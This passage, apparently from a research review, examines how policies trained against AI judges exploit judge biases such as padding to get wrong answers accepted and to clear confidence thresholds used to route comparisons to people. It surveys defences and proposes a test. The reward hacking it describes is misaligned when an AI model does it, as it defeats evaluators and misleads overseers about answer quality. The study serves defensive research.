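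The developer can also use the fresh labels to reset the threshold, but one threshold for all comparisons may not be enough. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.97 would send people the heavy-style comparisons, where the judge's confidence is 0.96, but also many correct verdicts with confidence between 0.9 and 0.97. And if people liked a slightly longer style equally well, a push of 4.4 instead of 4 would clear the new threshold.

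Each reset also has its own chance of picking a bad threshold by luck. To keep the total chance over ten resets to 10%, the developer can allow only a 1% chance per reset, which requires more human labels or lower coverage.

### Changing how the judge works

A developer can also make the judge harder to exploit. Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the solution accepted 72% of a trained policy's wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to write its own answer before assessing the policy's. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and training rewarded the policy only when the two answers matched. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

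This method needs a judge that can solve the task and an answer that software can match. When a 1.7-billion-parameter judge had to write its own code first, the gap between approval and correctness grew slightly, because most of its own solutions were wrong. It is also unclear how to apply the method to essays or advice, where many answers can be good.

Kenton and colleagues instead trained the policy to criticise its own answers as well as write them. The judge read each solution along with a critique, and the critic got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training rewarded correct answers directly. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. The method needed a limit on the critique's length, because without one the critic soon got the judge to reject almost every solution, right or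 wrong.

### Why the risk to routed pipelines is still an inference

No study reviewed here trained a policy with people labelling the uncertain comparisons and then measured whether the policy's answers moved above the routing threshold. Xu and colleagues came closest by using a live router in training, but it sent uncertain pairs to a stronger AI judge instead of people.

Before training, Wang set a fixed score above which each judge would accept an answer. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, the share of wrong answers above that score rose from 27% to 86%. Wang did not use this threshold for routing, but a routing threshold could become unreliable in the same way.

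Human labels might make a routed pipeline safer than these experiments suggest. People would penalise mild padding, and the reward model might then penalise heavy padding too. But people would see few of the comparisons where the judge's bias is strongest, so the reward model might still favour padding in those cases.

Researchers could test the effect of routing cheaply on mathematics problems, using the answer key in place of human labelers. They would train three policies: one on the judge's labels alone, one with the key deciding the comparisons the judge is uncertain about, and one with the key deciding the same number of comparisons chosen at random. They would then track how many of the judge's remaining labels are wrong as training proceeds. If routing protects the policy, these errors should grow more slowly in the second run than in the first. If the policy exploits the confidence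 threshold used for routing, the judge should increasingly prefer wrong answers with confidence above that threshold, and the third run would show whether checking comparisons at random works better.
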